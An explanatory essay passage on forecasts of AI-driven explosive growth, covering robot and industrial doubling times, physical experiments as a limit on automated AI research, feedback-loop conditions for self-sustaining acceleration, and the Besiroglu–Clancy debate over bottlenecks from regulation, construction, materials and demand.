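*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses a method that depends less on wages. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on each industry's equipment. He uses these to find the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could expand with today's production methods. The table below converts growth rates from his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, into doubling times in years. Each row adds an obstacle to those above it.

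| Obstacles included | Equipment used as now | Equipment used around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and chips | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Robots and chips add little to the doubling time. A $30,000 robot replacing workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy takes about a year to double, because each robot also needs machines, materials and electricity. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output, while construction is nearly a fifth. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

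Consumption makes the biggest difference. In the last row, households consume roughly half of the output that could have gone into expansion. If equipment is used as it is now, growth is then about 26% a year, slightly too slow to count as explosive.

### Faster doublings

Binder's table holds technology fixed, but each doubling of the robot stock could make the next one easier. In most of the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. They guess that the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

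Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. Ten doublings then take about five and a half years, instead of ten years at a constant pace. At the ends of the range, ten doublings take two years or seven and a half years.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. They conclude that robot populations could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison shows that physics allows fast copying, but it is weak evidence about industry. Laboratory flies are given prepared food, whereas an automated economy would have to produce its own inputs, including steel and electricity. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one slow kind of equipment could hold back the rest.

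The *AI 2027* scenario requires doubling times much shorter than a year. In it, the United States uses superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's authors, puts superintelligence in early 2028 and the automation of most of the economy in about 2029.

Suppose this takes 100 million robots and the world has 300,000 at the start of 2028. The stock would have to double about every three months to reach 100 million by the end of 2029. If the first doubling took a year, only the most favourable learning rate in Davidson and Hadshar's range would meet that deadline. The timetable is more plausible if "most of the economy" means most of its value, since much of that value comes from cognitive work.

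A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that factories would make a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Epoch AI expects output of about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 on current trends. To grow from that rate to a billion a year within a year, production would have to double about every month.

### What could slow the doublings

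Binder's growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of buildings and machines. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories and metalworks. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how long moving from today's mix to the right one would take if living standards didn't fall. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large industry and expensive to expand. If half of output is saved and construction delays average six months, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years.

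That is about 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the second. If energy is a fair guide to the whole economy, as Binder suggests, full automation wouldn't bring explosive growth for the first four years or so. Taking apart existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and few parts of a house would be useful in a factory.

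He leaves out the extra cost of building quickly, which GATE includes as adjustment costs. Suppose a set of machines could double itself in a year at normal prices. With GATE's default adjustment costs for ordinary capital, it would grow by 73% that year and double in about 15 months. With the much higher costs GATE sets for chips, it would grow by about 28% and take 2.8 years to double. Robot factories probably fall between the two. Epoch AI points out that reducers require micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and don't need clean rooms, so their makers should be able to expand more easily than chipmakers.

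Metals are unlikely to be a serious limit. Even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took ten times as much equipment, Binder's estimate of the growth rate would hardly change. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large with current methods would use up most of the reserves. With equipment running around the clock, switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The 18-month figure assumes four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that this is far too little for a reliable supply, so the true slowdown could be larger.

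Construction delays matter less than they seem to, because builders spread their spending over the whole project. A factory that takes four years to build ties up its materials for about two years on average. If all buildings took that long, the doubling time would rise from about 11 months to 17.

Permits cause a different kind of delay, which the calculation leaves out. If approvals for a power station take three years and the economy doubles every year, its owners have to apply now for eight times their present capacity to keep up with demand, and most planning offices would find an application that large hard to approve.

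The input-output tables can also hide a shortage of a single part. Binder's most detailed version has 398 industries, so a specialised product like a reducer is grouped with many others. Readers in the same discussion raised this problem for advanced chips, which some people expect to be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment to slow growth much, but conceded he might have missed a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Even a part that makes up a tiny share of the cost can stop production if nobody can make more of it for two years.

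### Using human hands in the meantime

AI could raise physical output before there are many robots by telling people what to do. Davidson and Hadshar imagine AI watching and advising each worker and coordinating whole factories. This needs only cognitive AI, so it could start while engineers are still working on robot hands.

"The Industrial Explosion" estimates that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers who performed like today's best would produce about twice as much, and companies run like today's best would produce about three times as much. Moving people out of cognitive jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying the three factors gives twelve, which the paper rounds down to ten.

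The first two factors probably overlap, because well-run companies hire and train better workers. The best workers' advantage also comes partly from manual skill. An apprentice plasterer can hear through an earpiece when the wall is uneven, but she will still need months of practice to get it smooth.

The extra workers would need tools too. Suppose more and better workers quadruple the amount of labour, equipment stays the same, and labour receives two thirds of income. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment is 1, output rises about 2.5-fold. With the full threefold gain from better management, output rises about 7.5-fold instead of 12-fold.

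Even a smaller gain could matter for growth. A tenfold rise over five years is about 58% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth, while a threefold rise is about 25%. The speed of the gain would depend on how quickly companies reorganised and whether workers would accept an AI watching every movement. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the gain might reduce freedom.

Having AI direct work in mines, parts suppliers and robot factories could also shorten the wait for robots. If this made these operations eight times as productive before capable robots arrived, robot production would start three doublings ahead. That would save three years if the number of robots doubled every year, or nine years if it doubled every three years. The saving would be much smaller if gear reducers or electricity were still scarce, because better instructions don't give factories more machines.

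## Physical experiments as a limit on automated research

Research takes experiments as well as thinking, and AI could make thinking abundant long before it makes experiments abundant. Automated engineers might design a thousand new batteries overnight, but somebody would still have to build the cells and charge them repeatedly to find out which ones last. How much this slows research depends on how far better thinking can replace testing.

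### Adding experiments to the research formula

The formula for technical progress in the background section treats research effort as a single quantity. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split it into experiments and thinking, which they combine with a CES function. In the notation of the background section, their model is

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−φ) · F^λ, with F = (γE^ρ + (1 − γ)N^ρ)^(1/ρ),

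where A is the level of technology, θ is a constant, E is the quantity of experiments, N is the thinking that people and AI do, and γ is the weight of experiments. As before, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, and σ now measures how easily thinking can replace experiments.

If σ is below 1 and thinking becomes unlimited, research effort F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) × E. For example, if thinking and experiments have equal weights and σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking can only double research effort, just as unlimited planning could only double the removal firm's output. Effort then grows only as fast as experiments do, and the growth rate of technology settles at λ/φ times the growth rate of E. If λ/φ is 1 and laboratories run 10% more experiments each year, technology improves by about 10% a year, however many automated researchers there are.

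The meaning of E depends on the field. Researchers test a new training algorithm by training a model with it, usually a small one. This takes chips and electricity but no laboratory work, so software can run the whole experiment. A physical lag affects this kind of research only through the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power stations. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took 10%.

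Research on chips, robots or materials also needs furnaces, clean rooms and samples, and somebody to handle them. Investment can increase all of these, but expansion takes years and requires more technicians until there are capable robots.

Some experiments, like the robot tests in the earlier example, take a fixed amount of time regardless of budget. A trial that measures whether patients on a drug survive for five years has to run for five years. With more hospitals, researchers could test more drugs at once, but no trial would finish sooner. The CES formula can't represent this, because E is the number of experiments and includes no minimum length for any of them.

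### Research in the two large models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model treats software research and chip research separately, each as a set of tasks in a CES function. Davidson assumes that AI can automate these tasks somewhat more easily than tasks in the wider economy. In the summary for Open Philanthropy, the median time from 20% to full automation is still longer for AI research (4.3 years) than for the general economy (2.9 years), because AI reaches the 20% mark earlier in research, before automation has sped up progress much.

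Davidson accounts for scarce equipment in chip research with the hundredfold limit on research speed described earlier. The model leaves out delays in general, including the fixed time a trial takes, so a chip process that needs a year of test production can improve as quickly as one that needs a week.

Experiments matter even more to Davidson's forecast of what follows full automation. He expects AI to go from matching human professionals at cognitive tasks to far surpassing them in less than a year. His main reason is that AI would raise the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency already doubles roughly once a year.

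If ρ is −0.5, his best guess for cognitive tasks, research effort could rise tenfold with a fixed stock of experiments only if γ were below about 0.32. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. If the other two thirds all paid for experiments, unlimited thinking could raise research effort at most 2.25-fold. This limit is too strict, because some of the money pays for the final training run and the stock of chips would keep growing. But it shows that the one-year forecast holds only if experiments are a fairly small part of software research or are easy to replace.

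In *GATE*, the planner pays for research on chips and algorithms with ordinary output, so research implicitly uses the same mix of labour and equipment as everything else. Labour and capital have an elasticity of substitution of 1 in GATE's production function, so enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of equipment, including laboratory equipment. Epoch AI's low default for λ slows research when spending rises but never stops it.

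GATE includes no technical progress outside AI, so a shortage of clinical trials can't slow anything in the model, and new medicines and materials can't raise output. Adding research outside AI would therefore tend to raise GATE's growth forecasts, even if slow experiments held that research back badly.

### Can AI research accelerate on a fixed stock of chips?

Whitfill and Wu mainly ask whether AI could improve its own algorithms at an ever faster rate without any new chips. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, so N grows in proportion to A while E stays fixed. Whether progress explodes depends on σ.

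| Elasticity between experiments and thinking | Condition for explosive progress | In words |
|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | φ < 0 | Discoveries get easier as they accumulate |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ)λ > φ | Thinking's share of the returns to research outweighs the growing difficulty |
| σ > 1 | λ > φ | The full returns to research outweigh the growing difficulty |

Whitfill and Wu find the condition for an explosion when σ < 1 fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could already have set one off. Progress could still speed up a great deal without accelerating forever. At γ = 0.3 and σ = 0.8, research effort could rise about 120-fold before experiments stopped the increase.

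To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As computing got cheaper relative to wages, these companies greatly increased their computing per employee. A simple regression gives σ = 2.58, so thinking and computing look like good substitutes.

But a test that was large enough for a 2019 model may be far too small for a 2024 one. In an alternative version, E is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate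 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

If experiments and thinking start with equal weights, multiplying thinking alone by 100 raises research effort about 35-fold under the estimate of σ = 2.58, but not at all under the estimate of σ = 0.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, a ratio 27 times as high, though the definitions may differ. A constant error wouldn't affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade would. The assumption especially weakens the near-zero estimate, because it amounts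 to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. That regression shows only how headcount varied with relative wages, after allowing for training compute.

The higher estimate is also open to doubt. Adding training compute to the regression made an enormous difference, but it should have made none if raw compute were the right measure of experiments. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether σ is above or below 1.

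Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI that could fully automate its own development might produce dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power. The argument is based on the paper's finding that AI software probably improves faster than the number of human researchers grows.

The comparison assumes that all the progress came from people, although the computing available for experiments grew as well. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the number of researchers doubles, and experimental computing grows 3.3-fold (all within or close to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect). Dividing the growth of algorithms by the growth of researchers gives a return to research, λ/φ, of about 1.6, well above 1. If experiments receive two thirds of the weight, the return falls to about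 1.1, which is just enough for an explosion if σ is above 1. At σ = 1, only the third of the return that comes from thinking counts, and the resulting 0.36 is far too low for an explosion.

### How close is AI research to sustaining its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value for σ. They ask how much one improvement in AI helps to produce the next, and call acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without more people or chips. The condition is

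return to research × effect of AI capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capabilities > 1,

where each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

They set the return to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. A tenfold increase in effective compute goes with about 15 more points on the index, so the last term is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

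They roughly estimate that, in the recent past, each additional point in a model's score raised engineers' productivity by 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point.

The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. They also note that when people work faster, research output rises by a smaller proportion, because labour is only one of the inputs. If labour has a third of the weight and σ is 1, the 9% falls to about 3%. The figure has been rising, though, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

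The need for experiments could end an acceleration in research. As AI makes thinking more plentiful, each further improvement in thinking adds less to research unless experiments keep pace, so the condition for acceleration could hold for a year and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

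New algorithms may also need more chips before they are any use. An appendix to the paper illustrates this with an extreme case,

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to a million without more training compute leaves C at 10,000. Real algorithms are less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, at 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. A brilliant automated researcher might therefore have to wait for a bigger data centre to benefit from its own discoveries.

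*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the shortage of human thinking in more detail. In its model, each 1% advance in technology cuts the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. This raises the limit on combined thinking by μ/(1 − σ)%, according to the ceiling formula for workers who can move freely, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. But the model explicitly leaves out the conditions under which too few chips for experiments or training would prevent an explosion, so it can't settle the dispute about computing.

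### When several kinds of research help each other

Progress that would stall in one field alone may continue if other fields support it. Better software can help design better chips, and better chips can run more software research. Higher economic output also funds more of both. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

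Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition with a matrix. Each entry shows how much 1% more of one thing, such as algorithmic efficiency or the stock of chips, raises the yearly gain in another. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

Suppose that 1% better chips raise the yearly gain in chip quality by 0.5% and the yearly gain in software by 0.6%, and that 1% better software raises the gain in software by 0.5% and the gain in chips by 0.6%. Growth accelerates only if the effects on a field add up to more than 1. Either field alone has only its 0.5 effect on itself, so its growth slows, but together the effects total 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and growth accelerates. If slow laboratory tests and chip production cut the effect of each field on the other from 0.6 to 0.4, the total falls to 0.9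 and growth no longer accelerates. Physical experiments could therefore prevent an explosion by weakening the links between fields, even if software research needed no laboratory.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Automating so little work outside software would require almost no robots. They add that the result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This condition is hard to meet in laboratory work, because physical tasks would also have to be automated quickly, and a test that takes six months still takes six months when a robot does it.

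The economic loop depends on how easily money can be turned into equipment. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, spending on chips and data grows one-for-one with output. If chip factories had a long waiting list, extra output would first raise the price of chips and only later increase their number, so the loop would be weaker than the formula implies. They also expect economic loops to work more slowly than the loop within AI research.

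AI could also make science more dependent on equipment. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson estimate how much people and computing contribute to new ideas in two established uses of deep learning. They find that this research depends notably more on capital than ordinary American research does. As a result, they expect each scientist to work with more computing capital, and growth to be permanently faster if deep learning spreads widely.

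Their conclusion is optimistic because investment can increase capital, but relying more on capital also makes research more vulnerable when capital is scarce. Suppose σ is 1 and capital's weight in research rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Ten times as much capital would then multiply research effort by 3.2 instead of 1.3. Ten times as many automated researchers with the same capital would multiply it by only 3.2 instead of 7.9.

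### Ways to get round the limit

Automated researchers could choose their experiments better. Whitfill and Wu give this as the main reason thinking might replace computing, because careful researchers design better tests and try ideas on small models first. If one idea in 50 works and better judgement raises that to one in ten, the same number of experiments yields five times as many working ideas. This approach also has a limit, though a high one, because even perfect judgement would yield only 50 times as many.

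The direct evidence comes mostly from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This is encouraging, but the win rate doesn't measure how many experiments the model would save. They also cite a 2026 study of autonomous AI research that found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

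Tests on small models save computing only if their results carry over to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative version, researchers who can learn from a model a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But if that factor stays constant, the conditions for an explosion don't change. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones. The finding that algorithms improve at different rates at different sizes suggests that this will be hard.

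Simulation can replace some laboratory work with computing. If a simulator correctly ruled out 90% of candidate materials, the same laboratory could get through ten times as many candidates. The remaining tests, or the chips to run the simulator, would then be the limit. Neither Whitfill and Wu nor Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much laboratory work simulation could replace, since the experiments they study already run on computers.

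Running more trials in parallel can speed up progress even when each trial takes a fixed time. Suppose engineers improve a chip process in three-month rounds, testing ten variants in each and building on the best. The variants' results follow a bell curve centred on the current design's performance. If the engineers tested 1,000 variants per round instead, the average gain per round would roughly double, so progress that would have taken 20 rounds, or five years, would take about two and a half years. Another hundredfold increase, to 100,000 variants, would raise the gain per round by only about a third.

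The usual formula for progress, with a constant λ, has no such slowdown, because each doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises growth models for assuming that this holds at any level of effort. Adding researchers helps only as far as they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. The article still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, so it argues more for a delay than for a permanent barrier.

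Equipment could also get cheaper and more plentiful. There is good evidence of this for chips, as the world's stock of AI computing grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a company's research computing grew 3.3-fold a year and the computing needed to train its models grew 4.5-fold, the number of full-size experiments it could run would fall by about a quarter each year. Building data centres also requires local consent, and opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

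A laboratory that now operates eight hours a day could do three times as many tests with the same equipment by running around the clock. It would need either more technicians or capable robots, and developing those robots also requires laboratory tests.

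## The dispute over explosive growth

The main forecasts of explosive growth assume that machines will do physical as well as cognitive work. Much of the dispute is about how long that would take, and how much an economy could produce while people still did the physical work.

### The argument and the odds

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the growth models behind these forecasts. In some of them, AI lets capital "self-replicate" because machines make more machines. In others, it lets capital "self-improve" because machines also do research. Self-replication needs robots or something like them, since software can't do physical work such as pouring the foundations of a chip factory.

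Besides the argument from accumulable labour in the background section, Davidson argues from history. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so another tenfold rise in the growth rate would have precedents. His colleague David Roodman fitted a model to this history, and its median forecast for the first year of explosive growth was 2043. But models of this kind imply that growth should already be about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Davidson's correction for this delays the forecast by about 40 years.

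He would trust these models only if AI could replace human workers, because the models assume that more output leads to more workers. In the past, a good harvest fed more people, who could plough fields and build mills as well as come up with new ideas. AI that could think but not do physical work would restore only part of that feedback loop.

Davidson describes the AI needed for explosive growth in two ways. In his thought experiment, it is a robot that can do any job a human labourer can do. Elsewhere he imagines AI that automates a wide range of cognitive tasks, replacing both laptops and the people who use them. He uses both to make the same point, although the second involves no robots. But he adds that explosive growth would need much faster automation of a very wide range of tasks, including production, and many of these tasks are physical.

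Erdil and Besiroglu also assume AI that can replace workers in most or all tasks. They leave the cost of robots out of their calculation and list it among the questions that could change their minds. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that forecasts like these follow trivially once labour drops out of the production function. That is largely true of the mathematics, but the forecasts still depend on what AI workers cost. If matching a human brain took ten times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, an AI worker would cost $150,000 instead of $15,000, and 30% growth would require people to save their entire income.

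One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments relies on the ceiling from the section on output and doesn't need full automation. If people still did 10% of tasks and could move into them freely, output could rise a hundredfold at σ = 0.5, or 58% a year over ten years. They consider this argument weaker than their others, partly because they have little evidence about how many tasks people would keep. Getting close to the ceiling would also take nearly unlimited AI labour, which might not be available. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

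*The Great Inflection?*, published in *Asterisk* in 2023, is the most direct exchange between the two sides. In it, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, discuss AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do. Clancy expects such AI to speed up growth but doubts that growth would become explosive. The table compares the odds each side gives.

| Who | What counts as explosive | What the estimate takes for granted | Chance |
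|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World growth above 30% a year by 2100 | Robots that do all human work more cheaply | More than a third |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output 30% above its previous peak within a year, this century | Near-complete automation | About even |
| Besiroglu, in the debate | Ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade | AI that can do most or all tasks | 65% |
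| Clancy, in the debate | The same | The same | 10% to 20% |

All these odds are conditional, so they don't estimate when capable robots will arrive. Davidson gets his overall figure of more than 10% by multiplying his "more than a third" by a chance of more than 30% that AI advances far enough this century. An appendix to his report gives an overall figure of about 30%. The two figures are compatible because the 10% is a lower bound, but quoting only one can make him sound much more or less confident than he is.

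### Tasks that people keep doing

Clancy's main argument starts from the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose invention requires many tasks, none of which can be skipped, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because the easy discoveries have already been made. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and the displaced inventors help with the rest, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. For growth to explode, automation would have to speed up a lot or reach every task.

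Clancy thinks the twentieth century fits this model. Machines took over unloading ships, working on assembly lines and doing calculations. Firms could build as many of these machines as they liked, and the displaced workers found other work. Yet US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

Besiroglu replies that people would have to keep many tasks for this to prevent explosive growth. If AI did 75% of tasks, he thinks it might take a tenfold increase in digital workers to match a doubling of all human workers, but that chipmakers could supply them. By the CES formula, his figures imply a σ of about a third if nobody changes jobs, so he is being cautious. He estimates that output could still rise 10- to 100-fold if people kept a quarter of all tasks.

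Physical work alone could exceed that quarter. McKinsey estimates that it takes 35% of American working hours. If people kept all of it and displaced workers could move into it freely, output could rise at most about eightfold at σ = 0.5, or 4.5-fold at σ = 0.3. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach those limits in about eight and six years, respectively. An eightfold rise spread over 20 years would be only 11% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive.

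Firms might well take 20 years to automate physical work. Besiroglu argues that past automation was slow because each machine did a small part of the work and firms had to make expensive changes around it, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. This is convincing for software, which a company can install in a thousand offices in an afternoon. But a robot that unloads lorries needs a charging point, a repair contract and somebody to move the shelves. Physical automation could therefore continue at roughly its historical pace even if cognitive automation went much faster.

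Davidson gives two reasons to think that essential tasks won't require people forever. Humans may have a finite set of abilities, including the ability to learn new jobs, so machines that matched all of them would leave no tasks that only people can do. Firms can also redesign their work to avoid a task that machines can't do. Both reasons concern how far automation will eventually go and don't indicate how long it will take.

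### A long wait for the last tasks

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a version of this objection in which general-purpose robotics needs so much computation, data and research that automation takes many decades. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years would average 12% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive. They consider this one of the more compelling reasons for doubt but still think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

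Their first reply is that the compute gap between early and full automation is probably no more than ten orders of magnitude, and that developers would cross it in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. But a 10,000-fold rise takes 35 years at 30% a year, so average growth in their slowest case could be above or below the 30% threshold. The studies they cite for the size of the gap include Davidson's takeoff report, which covers only cognitive tasks.

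The other reply is that slow automation would delay most of the growth until it is nearly complete, as in GATE. Suppose σ is 0.5, workers move freely and machines take over one percentage point of all tasks every year. Output grows by about 4% in the year when the human share of tasks falls from 50% to 49%, by 23% when it falls from 10% to 9%, and by 56% when it falls from 5% to 4%.

This argument works only if the last tasks are automated as fast as the earlier ones. If the last few percent of tasks were skilled repairs in cramped and unfamiliar places, and each percentage point took five years to automate, going from 5% of tasks remaining to 4% would add only about 9% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that the final tasks are the most valuable to automate, and investors would spend a lot to automate them, but that spending can't guarantee when a robot will be able to rewire an old house.

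### Building sites and permits

Construction delays could hold back growth even after the robots work. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that physical capital, like a human population, might have a natural limit on how fast it can grow. They respond that China's output has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Reaching 30% would only require doubling the best of those rates, and AI could help with the building.

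Clancy accepts that such episodes make explosive growth more plausible, but notes that economists don't usually attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence. These countries were catching up, so they could use machines and factory designs that already existed. An economy that had just invented capable robots would have to build new kinds of factories before it could expand. Growth of 30% a year requires doubling every 2.6 years, which is within Binder's range of roughly one to three years.

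Ordinary delays between paying for a machine and using it matter less. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, spreading investment over a few years lowers growth only slightly. Depreciation has a larger effect. If machines and AI systems lost 30% of their value every year, the saving rate needed for explosive growth would rise from 20% to 40%, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

Regulation is harder to put into a formula. Clancy lists planning permission, environmental assessments, drug trials, and professional licences for plumbers and architects as well as doctors. He expects governments to update these rules eventually, but through slow democratic politics. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a law could require people to supervise AI in hospitals, which would create a bottleneck even if the AI worked perfectly.

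The optimists reply that the rewards would be too large to refuse. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI is more like nuclear weapons, which spread despite imperfect controls, than nuclear power, which regulators held back. They also point to England's attempt to stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left despite a ban, until the government gave up. Besiroglu adds that the cost of training a given model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, and a government would struggle to police such cheap runs.

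These replies give much stronger evidence that governments can't contain software than that they can't delay construction. A steelworks is too large to run in secret. The smugglers carried designs to places that wanted factories, so their success is little evidence about places where residents object to a factory.

Davidson argues that one willing country would be enough. That is probably right, though it would take time to affect the world figures. Suppose a country with a fifth of world output grew by 50% a year while everyone else grew by 3%. World growth would start at about 12% and pass 30% only after four or five years, when that country produced more than half of world output.

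### Land, energy and materials

Even if robots and chips multiply, the Earth's fixed size could limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu begin with a rough estimate, based on history, of how likely a new bottleneck is. Growth has sped up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the agricultural era, and one important bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared in that time. If bottlenecks keep appearing at that rate, there is a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold again.

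They then lower the estimate by looking at particular resources. Sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and roads cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if land use had to rise in step with output, output could grow to about 67 times today's level, which would take 16 years at 30% a year.

Limited land and sunlight probably wouldn't stop a boom from starting. But habitable land includes farms and forests people want to keep, and using sunlight requires installing panels. The limit that matters in the first decade is how fast an economy can build power stations and mines.

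When Clancy mentions rare earth metals, Besiroglu replies that a material would be a serious bottleneck only if the economy needed it, even advanced technology couldn't find a substitute, and no effort could raise its supply about tenfold. Few materials are likely to meet all three conditions. But his test doesn't account for how long a shortage lasts, and a material that met the conditions for only five years could still delay robots by five years.

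### Experiments and apprenticeships

Some processes, such as crops growing, diseases progressing and rockets blowing up on the launch pad (Clancy's examples), take time however clever the people in charge are. Besiroglu replies that a thousand times as much thinking would produce better experiments, more simulation and more tests in parallel, so engineers could launch a hundred different rockets at once instead of one a year. These methods can shorten research a good deal but have limits, as discussed in the previous section, and Clancy fairly objects that nobody knows how far they would go.

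He also points out that much of what people know about their jobs has never been written down. A robot might therefore have to learn plumbing at the speed of a human apprentice, because the work produces examples only that fast.

Copying trained AI systems would avoid much of this delay. Erdil and Besiroglu note that developers can train one system and then run it in many places, which nobody can do with a person. If robot plumbers needed a four-year apprenticeship, only the first would have to complete it, because later ones could run copies of the trained system. The delay would be longer than four years if plumbing differed so much between cities or types of building that robots had to learn it repeatedly.

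### What people would buy

Baumol's cost disease could also limit the gains from automating cognitive work, because demand for that work would soon be met. In Davidson's example, machines made food so plentiful that better tractors now add little to total output. Clancy expects the same of sectors that AI transforms, unless demand for what they produce grows dramatically.

Spending would also shift to things people want from other people, such as live concerts. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this preference can't do much to stop growth. They set σ at 0.7 and guess that people would insist on a human for 5% to 10% of today's tasks. Output could then still rise between 2,000-fold and 22,000-fold. But their guess covers only tasks where customers want a person. If robots didn't arrive and physical tasks made up 35% of the total, the same formula would limit the rise to 33-fold, which output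 would reach after 13 years of 30% annual growth.

AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* objects that growth of 30% a year would mean massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. The food example is weak because, although ten years of such growth would raise output 14-fold, people would spend the extra money on other things rather than eat 14 times as much. Energy and housing are better examples, since people probably would want much more of both, and supplying them requires construction.

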